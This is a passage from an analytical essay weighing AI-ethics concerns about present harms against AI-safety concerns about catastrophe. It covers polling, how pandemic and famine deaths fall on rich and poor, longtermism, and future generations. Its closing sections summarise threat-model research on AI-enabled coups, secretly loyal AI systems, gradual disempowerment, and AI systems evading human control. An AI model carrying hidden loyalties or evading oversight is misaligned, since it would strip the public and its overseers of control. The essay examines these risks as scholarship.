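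Some of what victims know also applies to catastrophic risks. The Dutch parents learned how long officials can go on trusting a system after people complain about it. That experience is a reason to consult them about whether a company would switch off a dangerous model at the first warning.

The identity of the people who hold a view also doesn't settle whether it is true. Extinction would be no less likely if every AI safety researcher were a rich White man from California. But a group's agreement is weaker evidence when its members are similar. If eleven forecasters are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all eleven take their opinion from the same forum, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Agreement among ethicists who read only each other's work is weaker evidence for the same reason.

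People who warned of catastrophe have also struggled to be taken seriously. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics until recently dismissed this research as "very fringe", in the words of AI professor David Krueger. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to what you feel when someone tries to recruit you to their religion. By Fricker's definition this was probably not testimonial injustice, because academics doubted the ideas and the movement around them rather than holding a prejudice against a disadvantaged group. But it shows that experts can dismiss a danger because of who is talking about it, which critics say also happened to the victims of biased software.

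These replies do not resolve the complaint about fairness. People may deserve a say in a decision because it affects them, even if they have no special knowledge. An extinction risk affects everybody, so by that standard a cleaner in Nairobi has as much right to be heard as an engineer in San Francisco.

### Is fear of extinction an elite concern?

American polls give little support to the claim, sometimes made by critics, that only privileged people have the leisure to worry about the end of the world. If that were so, poor people and members of minorities would worry less than others about the world ending.

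YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Overall, 16% picked robots or AI. By race, the share was 16% among White respondents, 17% among Black respondents and 20% among Hispanic respondents. By household income, it was 15% below $50,000 and 21% at $100,000 or more. The income difference is in the direction the critics would expect, but it could be due to chance because the higher-income group had only 242 people. The question is also an imperfect measure of fear, because someone can pick AI as a likely cause of extinction while thinking extinction very unlikely.

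Working in technology also seems to make little difference to how much people worry about human extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry.

Poorer Americans are more negative about AI in general. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in April that 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those with less than $50,000 expected more harm than good. Similarly, in a Fox News poll, 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters, and 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view. These answers cover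 jobs, prices, privacy and much else, so they don't show that poorer people fear extinction more, but they do make it hard to describe alarm about AI as a preoccupation of the rich.

Cross-country surveys are less informative because most cover attitudes to AI in general. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Wealth doesn't explain that pattern, since Brazil is much poorer than South Korea. None of these figures measures what the world's poorest people think about extinction.

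People can fear a risk without ranking it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports an early summer 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. That 6% includes everyone who chose AI for any reason, including bias, surveillance and lost jobs, so neither safety advocates nor critics who want present harms to come first can claim that the public shares their priorities.

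## Would a global catastrophe fall hardest on the worst off?

Safety advocates can reply that concern for disadvantaged groups is itself a reason to prevent catastrophe. Poor people have the smallest savings and the weakest hospitals, and their governments can't outbid richer ones for vaccines or grain, so a global disaster should especially worry anyone who gives priority to the worst off. This reply depends on who would die, and the evidence from pandemics and models of nuclear war only partly supports it.

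### Influenza and COVID-19

The best evidence for the reply comes from the influenza pandemic of 1918–20. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) uses death records from 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces to calculate the pandemic's *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected without it. These ranged from 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar. Income differences accounted for about half of this variation, and mortality was 9% to 10% lower where income was 10% higher. From this relationship, the paper estimates that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in 2004, 96% of them in developing countries.

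The 96% figure makes the risk look more unequal than it is, because about 85% of people lived in developing countries. A person there would have been roughly four times as likely to die as someone in a rich country. According to CIDRAP's *Study* (2006), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought even this gap might be too wide. He considered the projection for rich countries optimistic because it put their death rate at a third of its 1918 level. If rich countries' deaths were three times as high, the developing world's share of deaths would fall to 89%, and a person there would be only about 1.4 times as likely to die.

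Faulty death records may have biased the estimate in the other direction. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts to estimate that Japan lost about 3.6% of its people, at least four times the rate estimated from its death records. If poorer places generally missed more deaths than richer ones, the true gap was wider than Murray and colleagues found.

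COVID-19 fits the reply less well. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths at 14.83 million in 2020 and 2021. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* puts the total through 2023 at 22.1 million. *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics* breaks down a slightly earlier WHO estimate for the first two years by country income. The populations below are approximate, and the last column shows deaths divided by population.

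| Countries | Excess deaths, 2020–21 | People | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.64 million | 0.7 billion | 90 |
| Lower-middle-income | 7.87 million | 3.4 billion | 230 |
| Upper-middle-income | 4.24 million | 2.5 billion | 170 |
| High-income | 2.16 million | 1.2 billion | 180 |

People in the poorest countries died at half the rate of people in the richest. The high rate in lower-middle-income countries was largely due to India, which had 4.74 million excess deaths. Without India, that group's rate would be about 160, below the rate in high-income countries.

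Other estimates show a clearer disadvantage for middle-income countries. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled results for 79 countries, found 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income ones and 150 in upper-middle-income ones. In *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, the large region made up of central and eastern Europe and central Asia was hit hardest in 2020 and 2021, followed by Latin America. Bulgaria had the highest national rate, and Lesotho, a much poorer country, had the second highest.

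Age explains part of this pattern, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and poor countries have few of them. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) calculated from age, sex and existing illnesses that the disease would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They treated the African figure as a minimum because it assumed care as good as in a rich country.

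Some of the disadvantage reappears when people of similar age are compared. According to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, lower-middle-income countries had 52% of excess deaths among people aged 60 and over. About 30% of people that age live in those countries, so older people there faced roughly two and a half times the risk of older people elsewhere, although India again accounts for much of the gap. The figures for the poorest countries are much less certain, because Msemburi and colleagues had monthly death counts for only six of the 47 countries in WHO's Africa region and estimated most of the rest with a statistical model.

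### Famine after nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill far more people than either pandemic, mostly through hunger. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan use 250 nuclear weapons, producing 37 million tonnes of soot. In their model, most countries would lose at least half of their staple crop imports, mainly because the cold would damage harvests in the big exporting countries.

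The research that supplied their harvest figures also estimated each country's food supply in the second year after a war. It assumed that all trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The changes in the table are relative to 2010.

| War | Soot, million tonnes | US food supply | India's food supply | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | +71% | −1% | 255 million |
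| India–Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 | −60% | −5% | 2.1 billion |
| United States–Russia | 150 | −99% | −65% | 5.3 billion |

After the smallest war, the United States would have more food than before, because it would keep the food it now exports and people would eat some of the crops now fed to animals. Import-dependent countries in Africa and the Middle East would go hungry. In the larger wars, the cold would destroy harvests across the rich north, and a country's latitude would matter more than its wealth. Australia, which is both rich and far south, is one of the few countries that could still feed itself after the largest war.

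These numbers assume that the world hardly adapts. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), Florian Jehn notes that researchers disagree about how much soot cities would produce, with conclusions ranging from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Rivers, Hinge and colleagues found in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024) that the world could potentially feed everyone if trade continued and producers rapidly expanded foods that need little sunlight. But Jehn warns that people in low-income countries might still be malnourished without trade and substantial aid. Poverty may therefore matter more for recovery than for the initial loss of food.

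### What carries over to AI

None of these disasters involved AI, so their relevance depends on how an AI catastrophe would harm people.

An engineered pandemic comes closest to fitting the claim that a global catastrophe would fall hardest on the worst off. Someone who designed a virus with AI's help might produce one that kills young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, and poor countries would then lose the protection of having young populations. They would probably also wait longer for vaccines. Msemburi and colleagues report that in 2021 infections outpaced vaccination in many populous countries with little previous exposure to COVID-19. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* found fewer deaths than expected in three rich islands, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland.

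Rich countries also have weaknesses. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told CIDRAP in 2006 that their hospitals had almost no spare capacity and that about 80% of pharmaceutical products came from abroad. He thought people in developing countries might cope better with food shortages because more of them know how to grow food.

An attack on power grids may also fall less heavily on the worst off. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues modelled a worldwide loss of electricity, which they say coordinated cyber-attacks could cause. Without power, factories could not make fertiliser, pesticides or fuel. Once stocks ran out, harvests of the four main staple crops would fall by 35% to 48%. Losses would reach 75% in parts of Europe and the Americas, but most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

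However, a country can run short of food even if its own harvest survives. If it imports half of its wheat and half of those imports stop, it loses a quarter of its supply. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) found that economies that rely heavily on food imports are the least able to withstand failed harvests elsewhere. These economies are not always the poorest. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) compares countries' total imports with the size of their economies, and the figure is 17% for Nigeria, 18% for Ethiopia and 16% for the United States. This is a crude measure, because a country can import little overall and still depend on foreign fertiliser.

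An attack on payment systems would spare people who use cash or grow their own food, at least for a while. Among those who rely on electronic payments, a family living from one benefit payment to the next could run out of food within days, while a richer household could live on food it had stored.

If AI causes mass job loss, the first people exposed might be quite well paid, because a chatbot can replace an accountant more easily than a farm labourer. But a country with successful AI companies can tax their profits to support people who lose their jobs. A country that relied on call centres for income would lose those wages and have no such profits to tax.

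Loss of control over AI is the hardest case to judge. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, expect competition to push organisations to hand more economic, managerial and military work to AI. They write that people could end up marginalised or extinct if those systems pursued goals at odds with humanity's. Wealth might not protect anyone for long, since a fortune is useful only while banks and courts recognise it. Past disasters offer little guidance because people stayed in charge of the recovery in all of them.

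### Extinction and disasters that leave survivors

The reply is strongest for a *sub-extinction catastrophe*, a disaster that kills or ruins very many people but leaves survivors. Suppose such a disaster kills 10% of humanity, and people in the poorer half are four times as likely to die as people in the richer half. Then 16% of the poorer half and 4% of the richer half die. A prioritarian would have more reason to prevent this than a disaster that killed 10% of each half, because prioritarians give more weight to losses among the worse off, as the break-even calculations did.

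The more people a disaster kills, the less unequal its death toll can be. If three quarters of humanity die, the dead must include at least half of the richer half, even if everyone in the poorer half dies. Someone in the poorer half is then at most twice as likely to die as someone in the richer half. If 90% of humanity die, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, and in extinction both halves are equally likely to die. Extinction is still a terrible loss for the poor, but safety advocates can't argue that it would spare the rich.

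The two arguments also concern different people. The evidence on pandemics and famine compares countries, and its "worst off" are mostly people in poor countries, while many of the known victims of biased AI are minorities in rich ones. A Dutch parent whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud may be much safer in a pandemic than the average Nigerian. For someone who cares about the worst off anywhere in the world, the evidence therefore supports putting catastrophe first. It is a much weaker answer to a critic who speaks for a disadvantaged group in the Netherlands or the United States.

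### Torres's argument about elites

Émile Torres, who coined the term TESCREAL with Gebru, has used the difference between extinction and lesser disasters to criticise AI safety advocates. On the day the one-sentence extinction statement came out in May 2023, Torres wrote that extinction "would directly affect the elite, which is why they care". Torres thinks lesser AI risks that harm marginalised people don't attract signatures like these. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) reprints an edited version of the remarks.

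This is a plausible but incomplete account of motives. Rich people can buy their way out of many dangers, such as a bad school or a polluted street, but not out of extinction. Other disasters would reach them too. The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors but could still kill many rich people. A collapse of the power grid would damage farming most in some of the richest countries.

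Selfish motives could even help the poor, because a billionaire who wants to avoid dying in a human extinction has to prevent it for everyone. But billionaires can prepare for a lesser disaster by building shelters that protect only their families. If Torres is right about elites, society will spend too little on the disasters that rich people expect to escape. Safety advocates who reply that a catastrophe would fall hardest on the worst off therefore have good reason to give those disasters more attention.

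Torres also argues that marginalised groups lose either way. If AI kills everyone, they die too, and if resources go to preventing "hypothetical AGI dystopias", they lose because others continue to ignore them. But the two losses can differ greatly in size. For a benefit claimant who would otherwise live another 40 years, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about five months of life. Spending money on that may well leave her worse off if the same money would have saved her home, but it leaves her better off if the money would only have spared her a late payment.

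Torres's dilemma also assumes that prevention does nothing about present harms. Brauner and Chan, who helped organise the extinction statement, disagree. They attribute both present and catastrophic harms partly to competition and weak accountability, and propose independent audits of AI companies. Auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition, and Brauner and Chan think audits could also catch systems that evade human control. A claimant could benefit from such an audit even if a catastrophe was never likely.

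### Who gains from prevention

Measures that prevent a disaster protect both rich and poor. If a laboratory's safeguards stop someone from making a virus, nobody can catch it. Measures that limit the damage afterwards are easier to keep for oneself, because governments and families can buy vaccines, emergency food and generators for their own use. A programme that relied on these measures could save many lives and still widen the gap between rich and poor.

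Helping the most exposed countries prepare is also complicated, because the effect of a policy depends on the crop. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* tested two policies for countries that rely heavily on food imports: larger reserves and new trading partners. Both made wheat supplies more secure, and new trading partners were the better option for rice. For maize and soybeans, changing partners had little effect or made supplies less secure.

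Slowing AI down would also affect rich and poor differently. Suppose a pause delays by one year a medical system that would save 50,000 lives a year, all in the poorer half of humanity. Suppose the pause also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10% of humanity, 640 million people in the poorer half and 160 million in the richer half. The pause saves more lives in the poorer half than are lost to the delay only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.008 percentage points. Any reduction benefits the richer half, because the delay causes no deaths there.

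So a pause could be good for humanity as a whole but bad for the people who most needed the new system. The governments that imposed it could make up for this by paying for existing treatments. At the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for bednets, saving another 50,000 people would cost $200 million.

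## Future generations as people without a vote

Comparisons of how disasters affect rich and poor people count only those alive at the time. Most of the people an AI catastrophe could affect may not be born yet, and longtermists argue that no group has less power. Women without the vote could still march, petition and go on strike, but people who will live in 2200 can't do any of this today, or sue or bargain with anyone now alive. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill therefore calls future people disenfranchised. Many critics of AI safety believe that justice means listening to people without power. If so, it seems to require listening to future people too.

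Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that, if humanity stays on Earth, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come, roughly 10,000 for every person now alive. Politicians have little reason to think about these future people. John and MacAskill write in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, because voters reward benefits they can see before the next election and seldom notice costs that arrive after it.

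The imbalance of power is also permanent, whereas a minority that lacks power today may gain it later and change the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that living people can limit the options of people in the distant future, who can hardly do anything to them in return.

### Does "disenfranchised" fit?

Disenfranchising people usually means denying them a vote they could have used. The people of 2200 could not vote today anyway, so calling them disenfranchised is accurate only if they ought to have some say in today's decisions.

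Political theorists have two main tests for who should have a say in a decision. The "all-affected" principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, and the "all-subjected" principle includes everyone whom it binds or coerces. Future people seem to pass both. However, Schmidt and Barrett report an argument by Ludvig Beckman that present governments cannot rule future people, who will be free to repeal the laws they inherit. This argument works well for a tax law but poorly for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

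The all-affected principle would also give many living people a vote. Kenyan data labellers have no vote on the American laws that govern OpenAI, and foreign parents in the Netherlands could not vote for the parliament that made the repayment rules. Unlike the unborn, these people can speak for themselves, but speaking up has often helped them little. Future people are therefore one of several groups without a vote, and lacking one does not give them priority over the others.

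Giving future people equal votes can't be the remedy for their lack of a vote. If every expected future person had a proxy vote, living people would hold about 0.01% of the total. Future people are better compared to young children, who don't vote but whose interests adults must still consider.

### People who owe their existence to the harm

Future people's claims face a difficulty that children's do not because, as Broome noted, large policies affect which people are born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would not otherwise exist.

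Suppose lax AI laws today lead to a surveillance state, and Nadia is born under it in 2200. Under stricter laws, different couples would have had different children, and Nadia would never have been born. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the lax laws made her worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. Hiroko's choice of when to conceive, which Mogensen discusses, raises the same problem within one family. The problem doesn't affect the claims of anyone already alive.

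Many political philosophers reply that we owe it to future people not to create them in conditions that violate their rights or leave them below a minimum standard of life. Nadia could then complain about the surveillance itself, without showing that she would have been better off under other laws. But this reply permits large losses above the minimum. If the minimum is a well-being of 10, a policy that leads to a population at 12 wrongs nobody, even if another policy would have led to different people at 40.

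The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that people can owe a duty to whoever turns out to exist. A landlord, for example, owes the next tenant a safe boiler without knowing who that will be. This shows that a duty doesn't require knowing who it is owed to, but it is less clear that it solves Nadia's problem, because the tenant would have existed even if the boiler had been dangerous.

Utilitarians can avoid the difficulty by comparing how good the two futures are, regardless of who lives in them. By that comparison, the lax laws are bad but don't wrong Nadia, so the longtermist is again arguing about doing good rather than justice.

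### Extinction and a lasting bad regime

If everyone dies, Nadia will never exist and so cannot complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that nobody has a right to be brought into existence, and that preventing someone's existence does not harm them. This supports Barrett's view that extinction cannot be unjust to people who never exist.

A lasting bad regime, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to keep itself in power, would have victims in every generation. Suppose it rules 8 billion people at a time for 1,000 years and they live for 80 years each. About 100 billion people would then live without basic rights, and each would have a complaint. If humanity went extinct, only the 8 billion people who died would have a complaint, though each complaint would be graver. So the argument that future people have no vote supports preventing permanent tyranny much better than preventing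 extinction. A utilitarian could still think extinction worse if life under the dictatorship were worth living and humanity would otherwise have had a long and happy future.

Longtermists could try to close this gap with a duty to promote justice in general, owed to no one in particular. Schmidt and Barrett show that such a duty has strange implications. If the duty is to minimise injustice, extinction would fulfil it perfectly. If it is to maximise the amount of justice, it may require creating larger populations so that more people can live in just societies.

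### Floris on "expected persons"

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us. In his main example, people today can protect those who will live in 2,000 years from the worst of climate change, but they spend the money on trivial benefits for themselves. A generation in between solves the problem, so nobody in the distant future suffers. Floris thinks that today's people still wronged those future people by ignoring their claims when choosing. If the wrong occurred then, its victims must already have had moral status.

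Other philosophers say that future people will have rights only once they exist. Floris objects that whether people today wronged anyone would then depend on how events turned out. He compares the unborn with the dead, whose wishes we can respect for their sake although they no longer exist. He says people in the distant future are already *expected persons*, meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist.

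Floris gives expected persons a lower status than living ones. He argues that a chance to teach a deprived community is valuable only because teaching it is valuable, so the teaching is worth more than the chance. Similarly, being an expected person matters only because being a person does. In his view, future people will have the same status as us once they are alive, but until then our rights are more stringent than theirs.

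A grave interest of future people can outweigh a trivial one of ours. When the interests are equally weighty, living people come first, so a government that must choose between protecting the distant future and feeding people who are starving now should feed the starving. Floris concludes that the long-term future can be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key one. This gives critics of AI safety a principled reason to favour present victims without denying that future people have rights.

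Floris's ranking will not persuade everyone. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer recounts MacAskill's example of a hiker who drops broken glass on a path and harms whoever steps on it, even if that person lives in the future. Suppose the hiker has time to pick up only one of two pieces. One will cut a child tomorrow, and the other will cut a child just as badly in 100 years. Floris's view favours picking up the first, but someone who thinks timing doesn't matter could just as well toss a coin.

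Giving future people a lower status also may not prevent their claims from outweighing those of living people. If each future person's claim counted for only 1% of a living person's and claims could be added up, the claims of 10,000 future people would still outweigh one living person's by 100 to one. To rule out strong longtermism, Floris's view therefore needs a limit on adding up claims, like the one contractualists accept.

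Expected persons have their status because they are likely enough to exist, which raises a further puzzle about extinction. A company that made extinction nearly certain would reduce that likelihood, and so might remove the status of the people it was supposed to have wronged.

### Would future people be worse off than we are?

Future people have no vote, but they won't necessarily be poor. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people in a century will be about 4.4 times as rich as people today. On the common assumption that an extra euro matters half as much to someone with twice the income, a euro would do about 4.4 times as much good now. Schmidt and Barrett accept that this could justify spending somewhat more on the living. They also cite Parfit, who doubted whether inequality between distant generations matters in itself, since few people are troubled that thirteenth-century Inca peasants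 were worse off than we are.

But growth may fail in the futures that longtermists want to prevent. Suppose average income is €20,000 today, with a 90% chance that it will be €88,000 in a century and a 10% chance that a repressive regime will have reduced it to €5,000. The expected income is €79,700, so a savings fund for future people would mostly benefit people richer than we are. Work to prevent the regime would help people who would otherwise have a quarter of today's income. Whether future people count as the worse off therefore depends on the project the regulator is considering as well as on the average forecast.

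People can also be rich and still at someone else's mercy. Some republican theorists define freedom as not living under another's uncontrolled power. They think each generation dominates the next because it can shape the lives of people who have no way to check its power.

### Hupfer's Far-Future Priority Objection

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates show how strongly concern for the future could favor preventing catastrophes over helping people today. Hupfer reports that, by these estimates, $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives, while the same amount would add about 300,000 lives if spent on deflecting asteroids, 200 million if spent on preparing for pandemics, and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover.

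Nearly all of that trillion comes from the assumed number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, so $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. The table shows that reduction multiplied by three possible populations. The last is the population implied by a trillion lives per $100.

| People counted | Lives per $100 of AI safety work | Compared with bednets |
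|---|---|---|
| 8 billion now alive | 0.008 | One third as many |
| 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |

Hupfer's *Far-Future Priority Objection* is that people who repeatedly follow such figures will neglect those in greatest need today, especially in low-income countries. Longtermists usually reply that work for the far future does no serious harm in the short term. Hupfer accepts this for any single decision but not for a long series of them. A law might not openly discriminate against a minority, Group X, but gradually divert money from it to Group Y, which may be better off, leaving Group X much worse off after ten years. Hupfer thinks we could reasonably say that Group X has suffered serious harm, although nobody intended this or took away anything it already had.

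Longtermists could respond by promising not to cause serious harm, but Hupfer argues that this creates a dilemma. If the ban on harm is absolute, repeatedly putting the future first is wrong and longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can override the ban, they always will, because trillions of future lives are always at stake. Longtermists must then either accept the neglect of present people or find a new principle that sometimes puts present people first without abandoning longtermism. Hupfer considers and rejects several such principles.

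The weak point in the objection is the step from neglect to harm. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 spent on bednets saves one life, so a donor who moves that sum to AI safety lets one person die. If the donor has failed to help but has not harmed anyone, it is not obvious why a thousand such choices add up to a harm. The Group X case is more persuasive because a state made the law, and a state owes its citizens fair treatment. Hupfer's objection therefore applies better to a government that neglects its own poor than to private donors. Young's account of structural injustice can also support it.

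Hupfer's dilemma is harder to escape. A government could cap far-future spending at 1% of its budget, for example, but someone who wants to do the most good would need a reason to stop there. One reason might be that returns diminish as the best projects run out. But even if humanity never leaves Earth, AI safety work would have to become more than 4,000 times less effective before bednets did more good. People who regard the future as one key priority among several can simply set the cap, so the dilemma is mainly a problem for strong longtermists, who say that effects on the future should usually determine what we do.

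### Who speaks for the unborn?

Future people can't vote, so they haven't elected anyone who claims to speak for them, including philosophers, the funders of AI safety and the heads of AI companies. They also can't dismiss or correct a spokesperson who gets their interests wrong. Critics who object to a small group of experts ranking the risks for everyone else can object to these spokespeople on the same grounds.

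John and MacAskill propose three reforms meant to represent future generations better. Government research institutes would study long-term trends, and "posterity impact statements" would make legislators publish the expected long-run effects of new laws. Permanent futures assemblies of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid well, would advise the government on behalf of future generations. In a country where a tenth of people are poor, an assembly of 200 would have about 20 poor members, which is probably more than the boards of most AI safety funders have.

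John and MacAskill's most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Its members would be chosen largely by lot, and every law would need the consent of both houses. Decades later, officials would set the members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. In one version, the upper house sitting at that time would set the pensions instead, so each house would have to consider how its successors would judge it. John and MacAskill admit that the proposal is speculative. The upper house could block a law that borrowed money to help poor families now, although they want a constitution that protects the basic rights of both present and future people.

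Voters might not want any of this. Schmidt and Barrett explain that, on common theories, a state is legitimate only if it has its citizens' consent, follows a fair democratic procedure or can justify its laws to all reasonable people. A longtermist might answer that an emergency entitles governments to act without such approval. But the danger to future people would never end, so the emergency would be permanent. Schmidt and Barrett warn that this should itself alarm longtermists, because it could entrench a dictatorship.

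### What existing institutions have achieved

Strong offices for future generations have not lasted. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill infer that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government, and they expect milder reforms to be safer. That may be optimistic, since Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 even though it only gave advice and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 study rated its reports useful or very useful.

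In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to their Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to consider the interests of future people, but it is not legally binding and gives nobody the power to act for them. The General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

Wales went further with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of later generations. The Act also created a commissioner to advise these bodies and review their work. After ten years, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found good practice in some places but little change across the system. The Auditor General for Wales reported that the law was influencing long-term planning, but that some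 public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. It is also hard to tell which decisions would have been different without the Act.

The commissioner has few means of forcing change. An economist told the committee that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Mick Antoniw, a former law officer of the Welsh government, warned that the law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The committee wants the commissioner to be able to start legal challenges. It also wants the Welsh parliament, instead of the government, to appoint and fund the office, so that ministers don't control someone whose job is to scrutinise them.

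This office spends much of its effort on people alive today. The *Future Generations Report 2025* (Future Generations Wales, 2025) asks politicians to set out how they will reduce poverty and inequality as well as carbon emissions. In November 2026 the commissioner, Derek Walker, argued for better pay now in *Workers need Real Living Wage to prepare for a changing world*. The same month he called for a pause on approving AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity soon backed him (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Gebru or Crary could support most of these demands, none of which depends on a risk of extinction.

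## Concentrated power as both an injustice and a catastrophe

A lasting dictatorship that relied on AI would harm both people alive now and future generations. Some people in both AI ethics and AI safety therefore see concentrated power as a shared danger. They fear that AI will let a few people or companies rule without needing anyone else's labour or consent. Relational egalitarians would call that domination, even if living standards rose. Such rule could also be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove the rulers, since Bostrom's definition of the term covers more than extinction.

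### How rulers could stop needing other people

Even dictators depend on many people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A ruler who cancels elections still has to find people to collect taxes and break up protests. AI could remove this dependence step by step:

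1. *Workers.* Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year in tax, €60 billion of it from wages. A strike that halves wages for a year costs it €30 billion. If AI takes over most work and wages bring in only €6 billion, the same strike costs €3 billion.
2. *Soldiers and police.* People can refuse to fire on a crowd, or join it. Automated weapons could carry out orders that soldiers would disobey.
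3. *Officials.* Clerks, judges and tax inspectors can delay an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. A ruler who replaced them with obedient software would lose that obstacle.
4. *Surveillance.* If reading one person's messages takes an officer an hour a week, watching ten million people takes 250,000 full-time officers. Software could do it with a small staff, and the government could find the organisers of a protest before it began.
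5. *Rivals.* A group with much better AI than anyone else could plan faster, design better weapons and break into its opponents' computers.

Replacing many people with one system also makes refusal less likely. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, any of whom could stop it, and each is 95% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is 0.6%. If a single AI system does all 100 jobs and is also 95% likely to obey, the chance is 95%. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so the difference would be smaller, but a ruler would still have far fewer people to persuade.

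In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine how someone could deliberately use AI to seize power. The plotters could include heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI companies. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a particular leader instead of the law. They could also build in secret loyalties, so that an army might buy software that later obeys someone else. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

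Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. Companies would replace workers because their competitors did, and governments would automate their armies because other governments did. They compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer have much influence over the economy or the state. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford basic necessities.

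People who own shares in AI companies could live on the profits for a while. People who live on wages would depend on whatever the state chose to give them, as many benefit claimants already do. The Dutch parents had little leverage over the tax authority because they depended on the state in this way, and the fear is that nearly everyone will eventually be in their position.

The historical evidence suggests that needing citizens gives rulers a reason to grant them rights, but it doesn't show that citizens lose those rights once rulers stop needing them. Norway stayed a democracy after becoming rich from oil, though it was already one before it found the oil. No government has yet been able to do without most of its workers, soldiers and officials, so nobody has observed what happens to citizens' rights when a government can.

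### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects present harms to catastrophe more directly. She quotes Hinton saying that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh rejects this separation. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

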